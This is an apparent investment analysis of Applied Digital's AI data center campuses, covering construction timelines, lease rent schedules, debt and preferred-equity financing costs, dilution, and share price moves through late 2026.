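Revenue is currently a poor guide to progress. Applied Digital's AI hosting revenue rose from $203.0 million in the quarter to May to $262.6 million in the quarter to August, but 24/7 Wall St. attributes the growth to fitting out space for tenants. At the first building's rate, the 175 MW open by the end of August would have earned only about $66 million in base rent. Fit-out normally comes late in construction, so the increase is a good sign for the next openings, but fit-out revenue is separate from the rent due under the leases.

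### The delivery record

In July 2025, Applied Digital (2025) gave dates for all three AI buildings at Polaris Forge 1. It gave dates for Polaris Forge 2 that autumn.

| Capacity | Date given in 2025 | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris Forge 1, first 100 MW | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Opened October 2025 |
| Polaris Forge 1, next 150 MW | Mid-2026 | 75 MW on 30 June 2026, 75 MW by early October |
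| Polaris Forge 1, last 150 MW | 2027 | Expected in the first half of 2027 |
| Polaris Forge 2, first capacity | Late 2026 | No opening reported |

The 100 MW building opened on time, but the date was easy to meet. The company gave it at the end of July 2025, two to five months before the building opened, when a developer should know when it will finish. The building also took much longer than Applied Digital now says one needs, though this is forgivable for a first building whose design the company was still working out. The company had already spent $207 million on its AI data centers by May 2024, at least 16 months before the opening, and work had probably started earlier. In 2025 Cummins said the company had previously projected a build time of 24 months.

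The 150 MW building is better evidence, because Applied Digital gave the date about 11 months ahead. It delivered half of the building on the last day of June and called this "on schedule", which is fair if "come online in mid-2026" meant that the building would start to open then. A reader who took it to mean the whole 150 MW would say that the second half came about three months late. (Readers who want to check the dates should know that the company's press releases call this Building 2, while its leases call it Building 3.)

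Construction of the 150 MW building was already under way on 30 July 2025, so the full building took at least 14 months. That fits Applied Digital's claim of 14 to 18 months if work began no earlier than about April 2025. The company's estimate has lengthened since July 2025, when it said it had cut projected build times to between 12 and 14 months. The increase might reflect experience, larger buildings or longer waits for equipment. The longer range is the better one to use for unfinished campuses.

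#### Polaris Forge 2

The next campus due is Polaris Forge 2, Applied Digital's first for a hyperscaler with an investment-grade rating. In April, management said construction there and at Polaris Forge 1 was on time and on budget, according to MarketBeat's *Applied Digital Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). According to the annual report, Polaris Forge 2's first capacity was due in the second half of 2026 and the full 200 MW in early 2027. On 24 November, Prior still counted only the 250 MW at Polaris Forge 1 as operating.

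Accounts of the original plan differ, so it is hard to say whether this campus has already fallen behind schedule. CRN's *Applied Digital Sales Rise Amid AI Data Center Demand* reported in 2025 that the company expected an initial 200 MW in 2026, which would mean the plan has slipped by a few months. But according to AllMind, management said only that the first building would start to come online in late 2026 and that the campus would reach full capacity in 2027, which still matches the current plan. A December opening would come about 16 months after the groundbreaking, within the company's range.

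The campus's planned size has also changed. Both accounts describe two buildings totaling 300 MW, while the tenant has leased 200 MW. The other 100 MW could explain why the annual report's total of about 1.5 GW is higher than the sum of the leases. However, the 280 MW of power that the local cooperative mentions could not run 300 MW of computers, so the company may have reduced the first phase.

### Whether August 2027 still stands at Polaris Forge 3

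Applied Digital has not publicly withdrawn the August 2027 date for first operations at Polaris Forge 3, but its later statements are less precise. It gave the date as "during calendar year 2027" in its July results and as the second half of 2027 in its annual report. This need not mean a delay, since the company made the same change for Delta Forge 1. According to MarketBeat, the expectation for that site in April was mid-2027, and the July results give only the year. The power agreement for Polaris Forge 3, signed in June, also sets 28 August 2027 as the earliest start of its term.

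The August 2027 date leaves little room for problems. Major construction is unlikely to have started before the county's rezoning hearing on 19 May 2026, and both buildings were under construction by late July, according to the annual report. August 2027 is therefore 13 to 15 months after the start of work. At the company's pace of 14 to 18 months, a 150 MW building begun in late May would be ready between late July and November 2027, and one begun in late July would be ready between late September 2027 and January 2028.

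But the company promised only "first operations" in August. At Polaris Forge 1 it opened the 150 MW building in two halves, about three months apart. If it does the same here, 75 MW could open in August and the rest before the end of the year. That schedule looks achievable if the grid connection is ready. To complete all 150 MW in August, Applied Digital would have to work at the fast end of its range on farmland in a new county, while finishing three other campuses.

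Management aims to add more than 600 MW in the year to October 2027, which suggests that it still expects part of Polaris Forge 3 to open by then. The last building at Polaris Forge 1 would add 150 MW and Polaris Forge 2 would add 200 MW. If the two buildings at Delta Forge 1 are the same size, the first would add another 150 MW. That makes 500 MW, so to pass 600 MW the company would have to open part of Polaris Forge 3 or finish most of the second building at Delta Forge 1 early.

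The target is demanding because Applied Digital has to open more than twice as much capacity as in the previous 12 months, and at three or four campuses instead of one. One of these is in Louisiana, where the company has not yet completed a building. Its record suggests that it can build this kind of data center roughly on time, but is too short to show that it can do so in several places at once.

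### When the rent falls due

Applied Digital's accounts include a schedule of the minimum rent its tenants owe in each fiscal year ending 31 May. The company updated the schedule in its quarterly filing of 7 October, and the October figures below come from Prior's report of that filing.

| Fiscal year to 31 May | Annual report, July 2026 | Equivalent capacity paying all year | Quarterly filing, October 2026 |
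|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $451 million | 280 MW | $468 million |
| 2028 | $1.45 billion | 900 MW | $1.58 billion |
| 2029 | $2.25 billion | 1,390 MW | $2.36 billion |
| 2030 and 2031 together | $4.58 billion | 1,410 MW | about $4.7 billion (by subtraction) |
| After May 2031 | $27.1 billion | — | $26.6 billion |
| Total | $35.8 billion | — | $35.7 billion |

The third column converts the July figures into megawatts to show how much construction they depend on. The conversion uses about $1.62 million per megawatt, the average rent for the year to May 2030, when tenants should be paying rent on all five campuses throughout.

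Most of the rent for the year to May 2027 is already fairly safe from construction delays. The 250 MW now open will earn the equivalent of a full year's rent on about 220 MW, allowing for when each part opened. Only about 60 MW of the year's 280 MW equivalent depends on Polaris Forge 2 and the last building at Polaris Forge 1.

To collect $1.45 billion in the following year, from June 2027 to May 2028, Applied Digital needs tenants paying for an average of about 900 MW, more than three and a half times what it has open now. Even if Polaris Forge 1 and 2 were complete on the first day of that year, they would supply only 600 MW. The other 300 MW must come from campuses where the company had been building for less than a year when it published the schedule. If the first building at Polaris Forge 3 opened six months late, tenants would owe about $105 million to $125 million less that year, or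 about 8% of the total.

The figure for the year to May 2029 also leaves little room for delay. It is about 18 MW short of the full 1,410 MW, which is the shortfall if rent on one 150 MW building starts about six weeks into the year. On this reading, Applied Digital expects rent on its last building by about the middle of July 2028. Yet it says that deliveries at Polaris Forge 3 will run into "the second half" of 2028, which could mean December. If the last building opened at the end of that year, rent for the fiscal year would be about $110 million lower than in the July schedule. Rent-free months or unusual payment terms could change this estimate, but the schedule is hard to reconcile with a late-2028 opening.

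If each lease runs for 15 years from delivery, a delay would hardly change the $35.7 billion total, because the tenant would pay its rent later unless it used a right to terminate. But at a 7% discount rate, rent paid in 2043 instead of 2028 is worth about 64% less. The yearly figures are therefore more useful than the total for spotting construction problems.

#### What changed between July and October

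The October schedule has more rent in the near future and less after May 2031. The total fell by about $0.1 billion, roughly as expected after CoreWeave paid another quarter's rent. The change in timing could reflect faster construction, since earlier openings would bring rent forward.

Earlier openings cannot explain the whole change. The new figure for the year to May 2029 is $2.36 billion, more than the $2.30 billion that the July schedule gave for the year to May 2031, when every campus would already have been open for some time. Applied Digital must also have changed the timing of some payments or the way it counts them. Nothing in the October schedule suggests that the company expected a general delay.

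Neither schedule includes the November lease, which should bring in nothing before 2028.

### Whether the gap is unusual

A developer that signs leases before it builds always has more capacity contracted than operating, and the gap is widest when it signs quickly. Applied Digital signed leases for 1,410 MW in little over a year. If it had delivered every megawatt exactly 14 months after signing the lease, it would have had 400 MW in service by 24 November 2026, which is all the space CoreWeave leased. If delivery had taken 18 months, it would have had none, because its first AI lease was not yet 18 months old. The actual figure is 250 MW, helped by a head start on the buildings at Polaris Forge 1.

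Applied Digital's closest competitors, other former cryptocurrency miners such as Cipher Mining and TeraWulf, also commonly sign tenants before building. The credit agencies assessed particular projects at those companies, not each company's share of finished capacity, so their views do not show that Applied Digital's gap between contracted and finished capacity is normal in size.

Applied Digital compares less well with the established landlords it also lists as competitors, such as Equinix and Digital Realty. Each runs hundreds of data centers, so a late building delays only a small part of its income. Applied Digital's 250 MW should earn about $440 million a year at the first building's rate, less than a fifth of the rent it expects once all five campuses are open.

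## Whether the rent covers the cost of building and borrowing

Applied Digital's existing business produces little of the money it needs to build its campuses. Scott reported that in the year to May 2026, the company's operations brought in $89.7 million of cash, while it spent $2.87 billion on construction and equipment. Outside investors and lenders supplied most of the difference.

The rent at Polaris Forge 3 should comfortably cover the interest if Applied Digital borrows at 7%, and should still cover it at 9.25%. The margin is much smaller after the company also pays the investors who supply the money that lenders won't. As of late November, the company had not finished arranging the campus's debt.

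### How Applied Digital pays for a campus

Applied Digital starts with short-term money from a revolving credit facility, a loan it can draw, repay and draw again. It can use the facility on a site before or after a tenant signs. The company said in its July results that lenders had committed $430 million and could add another $120 million. The full $550 million would pay for less than a sixth of a campus the size of Polaris Forge 3.

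Lenders rarely fund the whole cost of a building, so the rest has to come from investors who are paid after them. Applied Digital gets much of this money from Macquarie, an Australian financial group, as preferred equity. Preferred investors receive a fixed return before ordinary shareholders get anything. AllMind's *Applied Digital Reports Fiscal First Quarter 2026 Results* reports that Macquarie's facility is $5 billion and that $112.5 million of it went to Polaris Forge 2.

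Macquarie's financing is expensive, with a dividend rate of 12.75%, according to Prior. Applied Digital has been paying the dividends "in kind", which means adding them to the amount it owes instead of paying cash. That helps during construction, when there is no rent, but at that rate a balance of $100 million grows to about $182 million in five years.

The dividends came to $60.1 million in the quarter to August, which implies that about $1.9 billion of preferred equity was outstanding. Applied Digital's May balance sheet shows a similar amount, $1.96 billion, for outside investors' redeemable stakes in its subsidiaries. Those investors also hold some common units in a subsidiary, so they probably receive a share of any profit on top of the fixed return.

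A bridge loan can fund construction until long-term debt is ready. Lenders led by Goldman Sachs lent Applied Digital $300 million to start the last 150 MW building at Polaris Forge 1, and the company repaid them in June with money from a bond sale.

Those bonds, which are senior secured notes, supply most of the money. A subsidiary set up for a particular project issues the notes, which are backed by specified assets, typically the building and its lease. Using separate subsidiaries should help protect the other campuses if one gets into financial trouble, unless the parent has guaranteed the debt. But it also means Applied Digital can't freely move money between campuses. About $2.6 billion of its $4.2 billion of cash was restricted at the end of May.

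### What the notes cost

Applied Digital has sold three large issues of these notes. Quartr's *Applied Digital (APLD) Q2 2026 earnings summary* gives the company's total debt as $2.6 billion at the end of November 2025, so that month's issue was no larger than that. The last column uses each building's average rent and assumes that running costs take up 10% of it.

| Notes | Size | Interest rate | What they pay for | Interest a year | Rent a year after running costs |
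|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, due 2030 | At most $2.6 billion | 9.25% | First two buildings at Polaris Forge 1, 250 MW | At most $241 million | $413 million |
| Spring 2026, due 2031 | $2.15 billion | 6.75% | Polaris Forge 2, 200 MW | $145 million | $300 million |
| June 2026, due 2031 | $1.59 billion | 7.00% | Last building at Polaris Forge 1, 150 MW | $111 million | $248 million |

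Once the buildings are open, the rent should be at least 1.7 times the interest on the 9.25% notes and more than twice the interest on the others. Prior reported that the company sold the June notes at full face value, so it pays 7% on the money it received, before fees. It sold the 6.75% notes at 98% of face value, which raises their cost to about 7.2%.

A strong tenant should lower the interest rate because the tenant's rent repays the lender. Scott describes an example from December, a $4.4 billion loan backed by computing capacity that CoreWeave supplies to Meta under contract. The lenders were relying on Meta to pay, and Moody's rated the loan five steps above CoreWeave itself. The loan yielded about 7.4%, roughly half the yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds.

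The pattern is less clear in Applied Digital's own notes. The company paid slightly more to borrow for Polaris Forge 2, whose tenant is investment grade, than for a CoreWeave building a few months later. Its rate also fell from 9.25% to 7% between November and June, even though the campus and customer were the same. The first building's opening, CoreWeave's restructuring of its leases, or better market conditions may have reassured lenders.

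Even in the summer, not every developer with CoreWeave as a customer could borrow at 7%. In July, Galaxy Digital, another company that expanded from cryptocurrency, paid 9.875% on $3.5 billion of notes for a CoreWeave-linked campus in Texas.

The tenant at Polaris Forge 3 has stronger credit than CoreWeave. JPMorgan credit analysts identified it as Meta, according to Scott, though Applied Digital has not confirmed this. The stronger credit makes a borrowing rate near 7% plausible, but Prior reported in November that government bond yields had risen and that investors were demanding a larger risk premium on top of them. A tenant with strong credit protects a borrower from only part of that increase.

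### A worked example for Polaris Forge 3

Applied Digital has not published a construction budget for Polaris Forge 3, so the cost has to be estimated from similar campuses. In 2025 the company estimated $3 billion for a 300 MW version of Polaris Forge 2, or $10 million per megawatt, according to *Applied Digital Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. That figure now looks too low, because the notes issued for Polaris Forge 2 come to $10.75 million per megawatt by themselves, although they may also cover fees, reserves and interest during construction.

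JPMorgan's analysts estimated in October that three campuses needed about $9.7 billion, including $7.8 billion (about 80%) of debt. If these are the repeat tenant's three campuses, which total 810 MW, the cost is about $12 million per megawatt. At that rate, Polaris Forge 3 would cost $3.6 billion, the same as the published figure for Delta Forge 1, which has the same capacity. The cost could be higher if JPMorgan counted only the money still to be raised.

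The first building at Polaris Forge 1 is the best guide to running costs. In the quarter to May, Applied Digital kept $39.9 million of its $44.1 million in base rent, or about 90%, after paying property expenses that the tenant did not reimburse. This figure is from one building in its first year and excludes head office costs.

The example below therefore assumes $2.88 billion of debt and $720 million of preferred equity, all from Macquarie at 12.75%. It shows rounded figures for the first year with both buildings open, using the two rent patterns estimated earlier from the lease terms.

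| First full year | Rent starts low and rises 2.4% a year | Rent stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $421 million | $500 million |
| Rent after running costs | $379 million | $450 million |
| Left after interest at 7% ($202 million) | $177 million | $248 million |
| Left after interest at 9.25% ($266 million) | $113 million | $184 million |
| Left after interest at 7% and preferred dividends ($92 million) | $85 million | $157 million |
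| Left after interest at 9.25% and preferred dividends | $21 million | $92 million |

Each percentage point of interest on the debt costs about $29 million a year. Going from 7% to 9.25% adds about $65 million a year, roughly three quarters of what the campus would have left in its first year if rent started low.

Polaris Forge 3 would look worse by accounting profit than by cash. Depreciation, the charge for a building's loss of value, was $14.1 million in the quarter to May for the first 100 MW building. At the same rate, depreciation at Polaris Forge 3 would be about $169 million a year. Even with debt at 7% and rent spread evenly, the campus would report a loss of about $13 million after preferred dividends, while still covering those dividends in cash. This helps explain why analysts expected Applied Digital to keep losing money through its 2029 fiscal year, as Scott reported in November.

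### Where the spread disappears

At $12 million per megawatt, the debt rate would have to reach about 10% to leave nothing in the first year after preferred dividends if rent starts low, or about 12.4% if rent is level. Higher construction costs could have the same effect:

| Interest rate on the debt | Break-even cost if rent starts low | Break-even cost if rent is level |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $15.5 million per MW | $18.4 million per MW |
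| 9.25% | $12.7 million per MW | $15.1 million per MW |

With low-interest debt, it would take a cost overrun of nearly 30% to eliminate the project's first-year margin. At 9.25% interest and a low starting rent, an overrun of about 6% would eliminate it. The published budget for Delta Forge 2 is about $15.2 million per megawatt, so costs well above $12 million per megawatt are possible.

These calculations leave out repayment of the debt. If the tenant left after 15 years and the buildings were then worth nothing, the rent after running costs would return the $3.6 billion and earn about 8.5% to 9.1% a year on it, depending on how the rent rises. The blended cost of debt and preferred equity is about 8.2% if the debt costs 7%, so the base term alone would just about pay for the campus. If the debt costs 9.25%, the blended cost is about 10%, and Applied Digital would need the tenant to renew,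 or the buildings to keep some value, to earn more than that.

At the higher rate, the signed lease isn't quite enough to secure a profit if the buildings are worthless in 2042. That assumption is pessimistic, because a powered site with a working grid connection should still be worth something then, and the renewal rent would be mostly profit if the debt had been repaid.

#### What six months' delay costs

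Interest on a bond accrues on the full amount from the day of sale. If Applied Digital had raised all the money and both buildings then opened six months late, it would pay about $101 million more in interest at 7%, or $133 million at 9.25%. Preferred dividends would add $46 million. If rent started low, the total of $147 million at 7% would be about 1.7 times the campus's first-year surplus at that rate. At 9.25%, the total of $179 million would be more than eight times the first-year surplus, though the surplus would grow as the rent rose.

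A delay at only one building would cost about half as much. Applied Digital would also pay less interest if it drew a construction loan gradually, because it would borrow less before it needed the money. The estimates exclude any damages owed to the tenant and the value lost by receiving rent later.

### Cummins's claim about the spread

Cummins gave two figures, low double-digit yields and borrowing at around 7%. The yield figure is reasonably well supported. If Polaris Forge 3 cost $3.6 billion, rent after running costs would be 10.5% to 12.5% of that. The yield would fall below 10% if the campus cost more than $12.6 million per megawatt and rent started low.

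The 7% figure applies to the two issues of 2026. Adding the 9.25% notes brings the average rate on all three to a little under 8%. Whether 7% is a fair figure for Polaris Forge 3 depends on a debt sale that had not happened when he spoke.

Cummins's account also leaves out the preferred equity from Macquarie, which costs 12.75%, more than the buildings yield. Applied Digital loses money on each dollar of that equity and makes it back on the larger amount it borrows from bondholders. This can still be sensible, because the preferred equity makes the cheaper debt possible. But with debt at 7%, the yield exceeds the full cost of money by about 2 to 4 percentage points, compared with the 3.5 to 5.5 points his comparison implies.

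Refinancing could shrink the spread further. If the notes for Polaris Forge 3 come due after about five years, like the earlier ones, refinancing the full $2.88 billion at 9.25% instead of 7% would add $65 million a year in interest. Applied Digital has no obvious way under the lease to charge that to the tenant.

### Debt, cash and interest in autumn 2026

At the end of August, Applied Digital had about $6.4 billion of debt and $2.9 billion of cash, according to Scott. More than 80% of the principal is due in fiscal 2031 or later.

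Cash is the more urgent concern. It fell by about $1.3 billion over the summer, even though the June notes brought in nearly that much after repaying the bridge loan. At the $2.07 billion of quarterly capital spending that 24/7 Wall St. reported, the remaining $2.9 billion would last a little over four months, until about early January 2027. Applied Digital can add to this with rent, payments for tenant fit-out, its credit facility and more money from Macquarie. It can also slow construction, which would delay openings. But it doesn't have enough to finish its campuses without large new debt sales.

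#### Two figures for quarterly interest

Press reports give two figures for interest in the quarter to August, $77.4 million and $113.1 million. The $35.7 million difference is most likely interest that Applied Digital earned on its cash. The company subtracts this income in the "interest expense, net" line of its income statement. The amount is plausible, because interest income in the quarter to May was $30.5 million higher than a year earlier.

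On this reading, $113.1 million is interest expense before subtracting interest income, and $77.4 million is the net figure. The notes support this reading, since at their stated rates the three issues would have cost up to about $119 million in interest for the quarter, allowing for the June sale date. Companies may also add interest on unfinished buildings to their cost instead of reporting it as an expense, which could explain part of the gap.

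The larger figure better reflects the burden of the debt, because interest income will shrink as the company spends its cash. Both figures exceed the quarter's base rent of $65.8 million. Scott added the preferred dividends to the smaller figure and got a total of 2.1 times base rent.

That ratio sounds alarming because it compares the cost of financing 600 MW with rent from the 175 MW or less that was open. A fairer comparison uses only the 9.25% notes and the buildings they paid for. Those notes cost at most $60 million a quarter, and the buildings produced about $59 million after running costs, with 75 MW of their 250 MW not yet open. Income from the first buildings was therefore close to covering the cost of their debt.

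### Which campuses still need money

On 2 November, Cummins said that about 800 MW of the company's 1.4 GW still lacked committed financing, and that the tenants for this capacity had credit ratings of AA or better. Prior's account does not name the campuses, but they are almost certainly Polaris Forge 3, Delta Forge 1 and Delta Forge 2, which total 810 MW and share one highly rated tenant. The three note issues cover the other two campuses, Polaris Forge 1 and 2, which account for 600 MW.

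The November lease added 150 MW three weeks later. At $12 million per megawatt, it would increase JPMorgan's figure for the money still to be raised from $9.7 billion to about $11.5 billion.

Applied Digital has not announced any notes for Polaris Forge 3. Mohmand, the chief financial officer, said on 23 November that the company expected to complete the "remaining project finance" for this campus and Delta Forge 1 in the first quarter of 2027, and for Delta Forge 2 in the second quarter. "Remaining" suggests some money is already in place. Construction of Polaris Forge 3 was under way by July, so Applied Digital must have paid for it with its own cash, its credit facility or preferred equity. It has not given a figure for any of these.

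If the debt sale goes to plan, the money will arrive five to eight months before the campus's planned opening in August 2027, when much of the first building should already be standing. Lenders would then be taking less construction risk, which could help Applied Digital get a lower interest rate. But if the market is poor in early 2027, the company could not wait long for better terms without endangering the date it gave the tenant.

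Some critics have confused these campuses with CoreWeave's. Ed Zitron, a writer critical of the AI industry, said on 4 December that Applied Digital needed $10 billion to build data centers for CoreWeave, and that both companies could collapse if it failed. Scott pointed out that the money is for three campuses with a different tenant, and that the loan that prompted the warning concerned another landlord's site. Scott estimated that Applied Digital's total obligations would pass $16 billion, counting the whole $10 billion as debt. Under JPMorgan's split, debt would reach about $14.2 billion and preferred or other equity would make up the rest.

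The five campuses should be able to carry that much debt. Their scheduled rent of about $2.28 billion in the year to May 2030 would leave about $2.05 billion after running costs. Interest would take $1.04 billion if the new debt cost 7%, or $1.22 billion at 9.25%. Preferred dividends on $3.8 billion would take another $485 million, and head office costs, excluding stock-based pay, would take about $112 million if they stayed at last year's level. That would leave roughly $410 million a year at the lower interest rate or $240 million at the higher one, before repaying any debt. Less would be left if Applied Digital kept adding unpaid dividends to the preferred balance.

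### Dilution and the company's reply

Applied Digital had 224.9 million shares outstanding at the end of May 2025 and 287.9 million a year later. Pawar put the count at 297.1 million on 31 August 2026. An investor who held the same number of shares over those 15 months saw their stake shrink by about 24%. Sirois's figures show a larger drop of 31% because they start from the average share count for the year to May 2025, which was lower than the year-end count.

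Applied Digital issued new shares to pay employees as well as to fund construction. In the year to May 2026, it raised $196 million by issuing common stock and recorded $220 million of stock-based pay, partly because it sped up some employees' awards.

Cummins has answered the concern about debt more directly than the one about dilution. He told an interviewer on 2 November that Applied Digital is "effectively a highly technical real estate business", with long leases and good tenants, and that it should not be grouped with companies that sell computing. He also said the company could still use construction loans and the bond market. Property companies commonly borrow most of a building's cost against its rent, but they rarely pay 12.75% on part of their financing.

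Applied Digital could finish all three campuses without selling new shares if Macquarie agreed to back them all. Macquarie's facility should have about $3 billion left, which would cover the $1.9 billion of non-debt funding in JPMorgan's estimate. Applied Digital's shareholders would still give up some of the income, because the preferred dividends are paid first and Macquarie may also share in the profit.

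The company's goal of 3.5 GW to 4 GW by 2030 would be harder to fund this way. Another 2 GW at the same cost and share of debt would need about $4.8 billion beyond what lenders would supply, much more than would remain in Macquarie's facility.

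## What the share price did after the announcement

Applied Digital announced the Polaris Forge 3 lease on 20 May, after the stock market closed. Dow Jones reported that the shares rose 6.8% in late trading, to $42.20. They closed at $48.02 on 21 May, up 21.5% from $39.52 the day before. Six months later they traded at about a quarter of that price, although the company had signed two more leases.

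### The first reaction

Applied Digital is listed on Nasdaq, where the regular session ends at 4 p.m. in New York and after-hours trading continues electronically until 8 p.m. Far fewer investors trade in the later session, and many large funds wait until morning, so a small number of orders can move the price a long way. The 6.8% after-hours rise therefore reflected the early views of a few traders. The next day, the rise was three times as large, and about 41.8 million shares changed hands, 59% more than usual, according to MarketBeat (2026).

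The wider market accounts for little of the rise. On 21 May the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose 0.2%, an index of chip makers rose 1.3% and Nvidia fell 1.8%, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026). Based on MarketBeat's figures, Applied Digital's shares tend to move about 5.7% for every 1% move in the market, so a 0.2% market rise would lift them only about 1%. Some other companies linked to AI also did well that day, but the two described in Kumaresan's *APLD, BE, GFS Stocks Hit 52-Week Highs* (2026) had news of their own. Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, had won a large customer, and the chip maker GlobalFoundries had secured federal funding.

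The starting point matters more. MarketBeat (2026) reported before the lease news that the shares had already risen 7.9% during the session on 20 May, from $36.62. Competitors were rising too. IREN, another former cryptocurrency miner, gained about 10.4% that day, according to ForkLog's *Bitcoin miners’ shares rally after Nvidia’s results*. Applied Digital's rise measured from 19 May would be 31%, but that includes the gain made before the lease news.

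The shares had also recently fallen from $46.71 to $42.56 in a day, according to an Investing.com quotation, *Applied Digital Corp (APLD)*, that appears to date from mid-May. The close on 21 May was only about 3% above $46.71, so some of the buyers may have been looking for a reason to return.

### Why a $7.5 billion lease added $2.4 billion

Applied Digital's shares were worth $11.29 billion in total before the announcement. The after-hours rise added about $770 million, and the full day's rise added about $2.4 billion. Both gains are far below the $7.5 billion of base rent, as one would expect.

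At a 7% discount rate, the rent was worth only about $4.1 billion in May 2026, or $3.7 billion after running costs. Building the campus will cost an estimated $3.6 billion, or slightly less in present value because Applied Digital will spend it over about two years. The base term is therefore worth at most a few hundred million dollars to those financing the campus, and ordinary shareholders must share that with Macquarie. If investors thought the risks justified a discount rate above 7%, the base term would be worth less than the campus costs.

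Investors had also expected good news, because Applied Digital had said in April that some of its lease talks were advanced. The shares had already gained 487% in 12 months (Ashraf, 2026, *APLD Stock Rallies After Hours On Massive New $7.5 Billion Hyperscaler Lease*). After a rise that large, the share price already reflected leases the company had yet to sign.

The $2.4 billion increase was oddly large. The renewal options could account for up to about $1.9 billion, but only if the tenant were certain to use all of them. More likely, investors raised their estimate of how many campuses Applied Digital would lease after this one, or decided that lenders would now treat the company better.

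### The reactions to the other leases

The table measures each lease from the last close before the announcement to the close of the first full session after it.

| Lease | Close before | Close after | Change | Market value added | Next session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta Forge 1, 23 April | about $32.50 | $36.35 | 12% | about $1.0 billion | down 3.8% |
| Polaris Forge 3, 20 May | $39.52 | $48.02 | 21.5% | $2.4 billion | down about 4.5% |
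| 150 MW lease, 23 November | $11.49 | $13.82 | 20% | $0.7 billion | down 12% |

Applied Digital announced the April lease at 7 a.m., so there was no after-hours reaction to compare with May's. The gain in market value comes from the Miami Herald's *Applied Digital adds $1B in market cap on announcement of lease*, and the closing prices come from MarketBeat's *Applied Digital (NASDAQ:APLD) Shares Down 3.8%*. The fall on 22 May is inferred from Benzinga's *Why Is Applied Digital Stock Moving Higher Tuesday?* (2026), which reported a 4.14% rise to $47.77 on the next trading day.

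The April and May leases had the same tenant, size, length and base rent, yet the second added more than twice as much market value. The contracts can't explain the difference, but investors may have been impressed that the tenant returned, or the shares may have had more room to rebound after their recent slide.

The June lease doesn't fit the pattern in the table well. Applied Digital announced it after the close on 8 June, and the shares rose nearly 9% in late trading, according to Stocktwits' *APLD Stock Surges Nearly 9% After-Hours*. That was more than the 6.8% rise after the Polaris Forge 3 announcement, even though the June lease was smaller. Prior put the rise at 7.8% without saying over what period. The gain soon disappeared. The shares closed at $42.70 on 12 June, according to MarketBeat, which attributed selling by small investors to worries about inflation and the company's debt.

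The 20% rise in November overstates how much investors valued that lease, because similar shares also rose sharply. On the morning of 23 November, Applied Digital was up 26%, Cipher 19% and TeraWulf 15%, according to headlines on M1's *Applied Digital (APLD)*. *Applied Digital Is Down 33% in a Month* (Moadel, 2026) linked the rally in AI shares to Nvidia's decision to restore Jensen Huang as chief executive. On the morning's figures, only 7 to 11 percentage points of the rise were specific to Applied Digital, or about $240 million to $380 million.

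Large moves are also common for this company. The shares moved an average of about 4% a day between 1 September and 7 October, based on daily prices in YCharts' *Applied Digital Corp. (APLD)*. *Applied Digital (NASDAQ:APLD) Stock Price Up 9.8%* (Rich, 2026) reports a one-day rise from $16.22 to $17.81 in early November, with no new lease. The full-day move after the Polaris Forge 3 announcement was much larger than is usual for the shares, but the after-hours move was not.

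### From $49.65 to $12.22

Press reports give two figures for the late-May peak, $49.65 and about $50.73. The higher one is an intraday high. M1 gives it as the top of a range whose bottom, $11.31, was the intraday low on 20 November, when the shares closed at $11.49. The $49.65 figure is almost certainly the highest close, because Prior dates it to 28 May and compares it with closing prices.

| Date | Closing price | Contracted revenue |
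|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $24.52 | $16.0 billion |
| 20 May 2026, before the lease | $39.52 | $23.5 billion |
| 28 May | $49.65 | $31.0 billion |
| 12 June | $42.70 | $36.2 billion |
| 7 October | $23.82 | $36.2 billion |
| 23 October | $18.25 | $36.2 billion |
| 20 November | $11.49 | $36.2 billion |
| 23 November | $13.82 | about $41.6 billion |
| 24 November | $12.22 | about $41.6 billion |

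The shares roughly halved between late May and early October, and then halved again. By 7 October they were slightly below their price at the end of 2025, although contracted revenue had more than doubled. Applied Digital's market value fell from about 44 cents per dollar of contracted revenue on 21 May to about 9 cents on 24 November.

Prior reported on 5 December that the share price had fallen about 46% over the past year, compared with 26% for the median company in the same industry group, IT consulting and other services. That group is a poor comparison for a data center landlord. Prior also noted that total debt now exceeded the company's market value. With about $6.4 billion of debt and 302 million shares, that would be true at any share price below about $21.

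### How much of the fall was the sector

Other companies that have moved from cryptocurrency into AI make a better comparison. ChainCatcher's *Bitcoin mining companies transform; AI craze drives stock prices to soar* (2026) gives rounded share prices for three of them on 27 May, and YCharts gives their share prices on 7 October.

| Company | Late May | 7 October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Digital | $49.65 | $23.82 | down 52% |
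| Cipher | $25 | $14.57 | down 42% |
| Riot | $27 | $18.54 | down 31% |
| Hut 8 | $118 | $89.32 | down 24% |

The three competitors fell by about 32% on average, so more than half of Applied Digital's decline up to that point was probably common to the sector. That leaves roughly 20 percentage points to explain. Three companies are a small sample, though, and Riot still depended heavily on bitcoin.

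In the autumn, by contrast, Applied Digital fell along with similar companies. Moadel reports that in the month to 24 November it fell 33%, less than IREN (48%) but more than CoreWeave (22%), which suggests that a sell-off in AI infrastructure caused most of the fall. Other companies also fell on 20 November, Applied Digital's worst day. That morning Applied Digital and its competitor Core Scientific were both down 12% and TeraWulf was down 10%, although Applied Digital ended the day down 18%.

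The decline was concentrated in one part of the market. The S&P 500 closed at 7,563.63 on 28 May (WTOP, *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 5/28/2026*, 2026) and was only about 5% lower in late November.

### The company's own troubles

#### New shares

Dilution explains very little of the fall so far. Applied Digital's market value implies that it had about 286 million shares on 20 May, and it had 302 million on 20 November. Its market value fell 67% between 20 May and 24 November, almost as much as the 69% fall in the share price. If the new shares had caused most of the decline, market value would have fallen much less.

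Any future share sale would dilute existing owners far more at a low share price. To raise $1 billion at $39.52 a share, Applied Digital would have had to issue about 25 million shares, or 9% of its total. At $12.22, it would need to issue 82 million, or 27%. Investors who expect a share sale therefore have a reason to sell first.

#### CoreWeave

CoreWeave's difficulties fit the timing of the November fall better than that of the summer fall. As late as August, strong results from CoreWeave and other AI companies helped lift Applied Digital's shares to $31.16, according to Barchart. By November, CoreWeave had become a worry. In *Applied Digital Is Down 41% This Year*, Moadel (2026) wrote that CoreWeave, construction deadlines and the cost of debt would decide whether the shares recovered.

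However, CoreWeave's shares fell less than Applied Digital's over the month. If fear of a CoreWeave default had been the main cause, CoreWeave's shares would probably have fallen at least as far, because Applied Digital, as the landlord, has other tenants and would keep the building.

#### Borrowing costs

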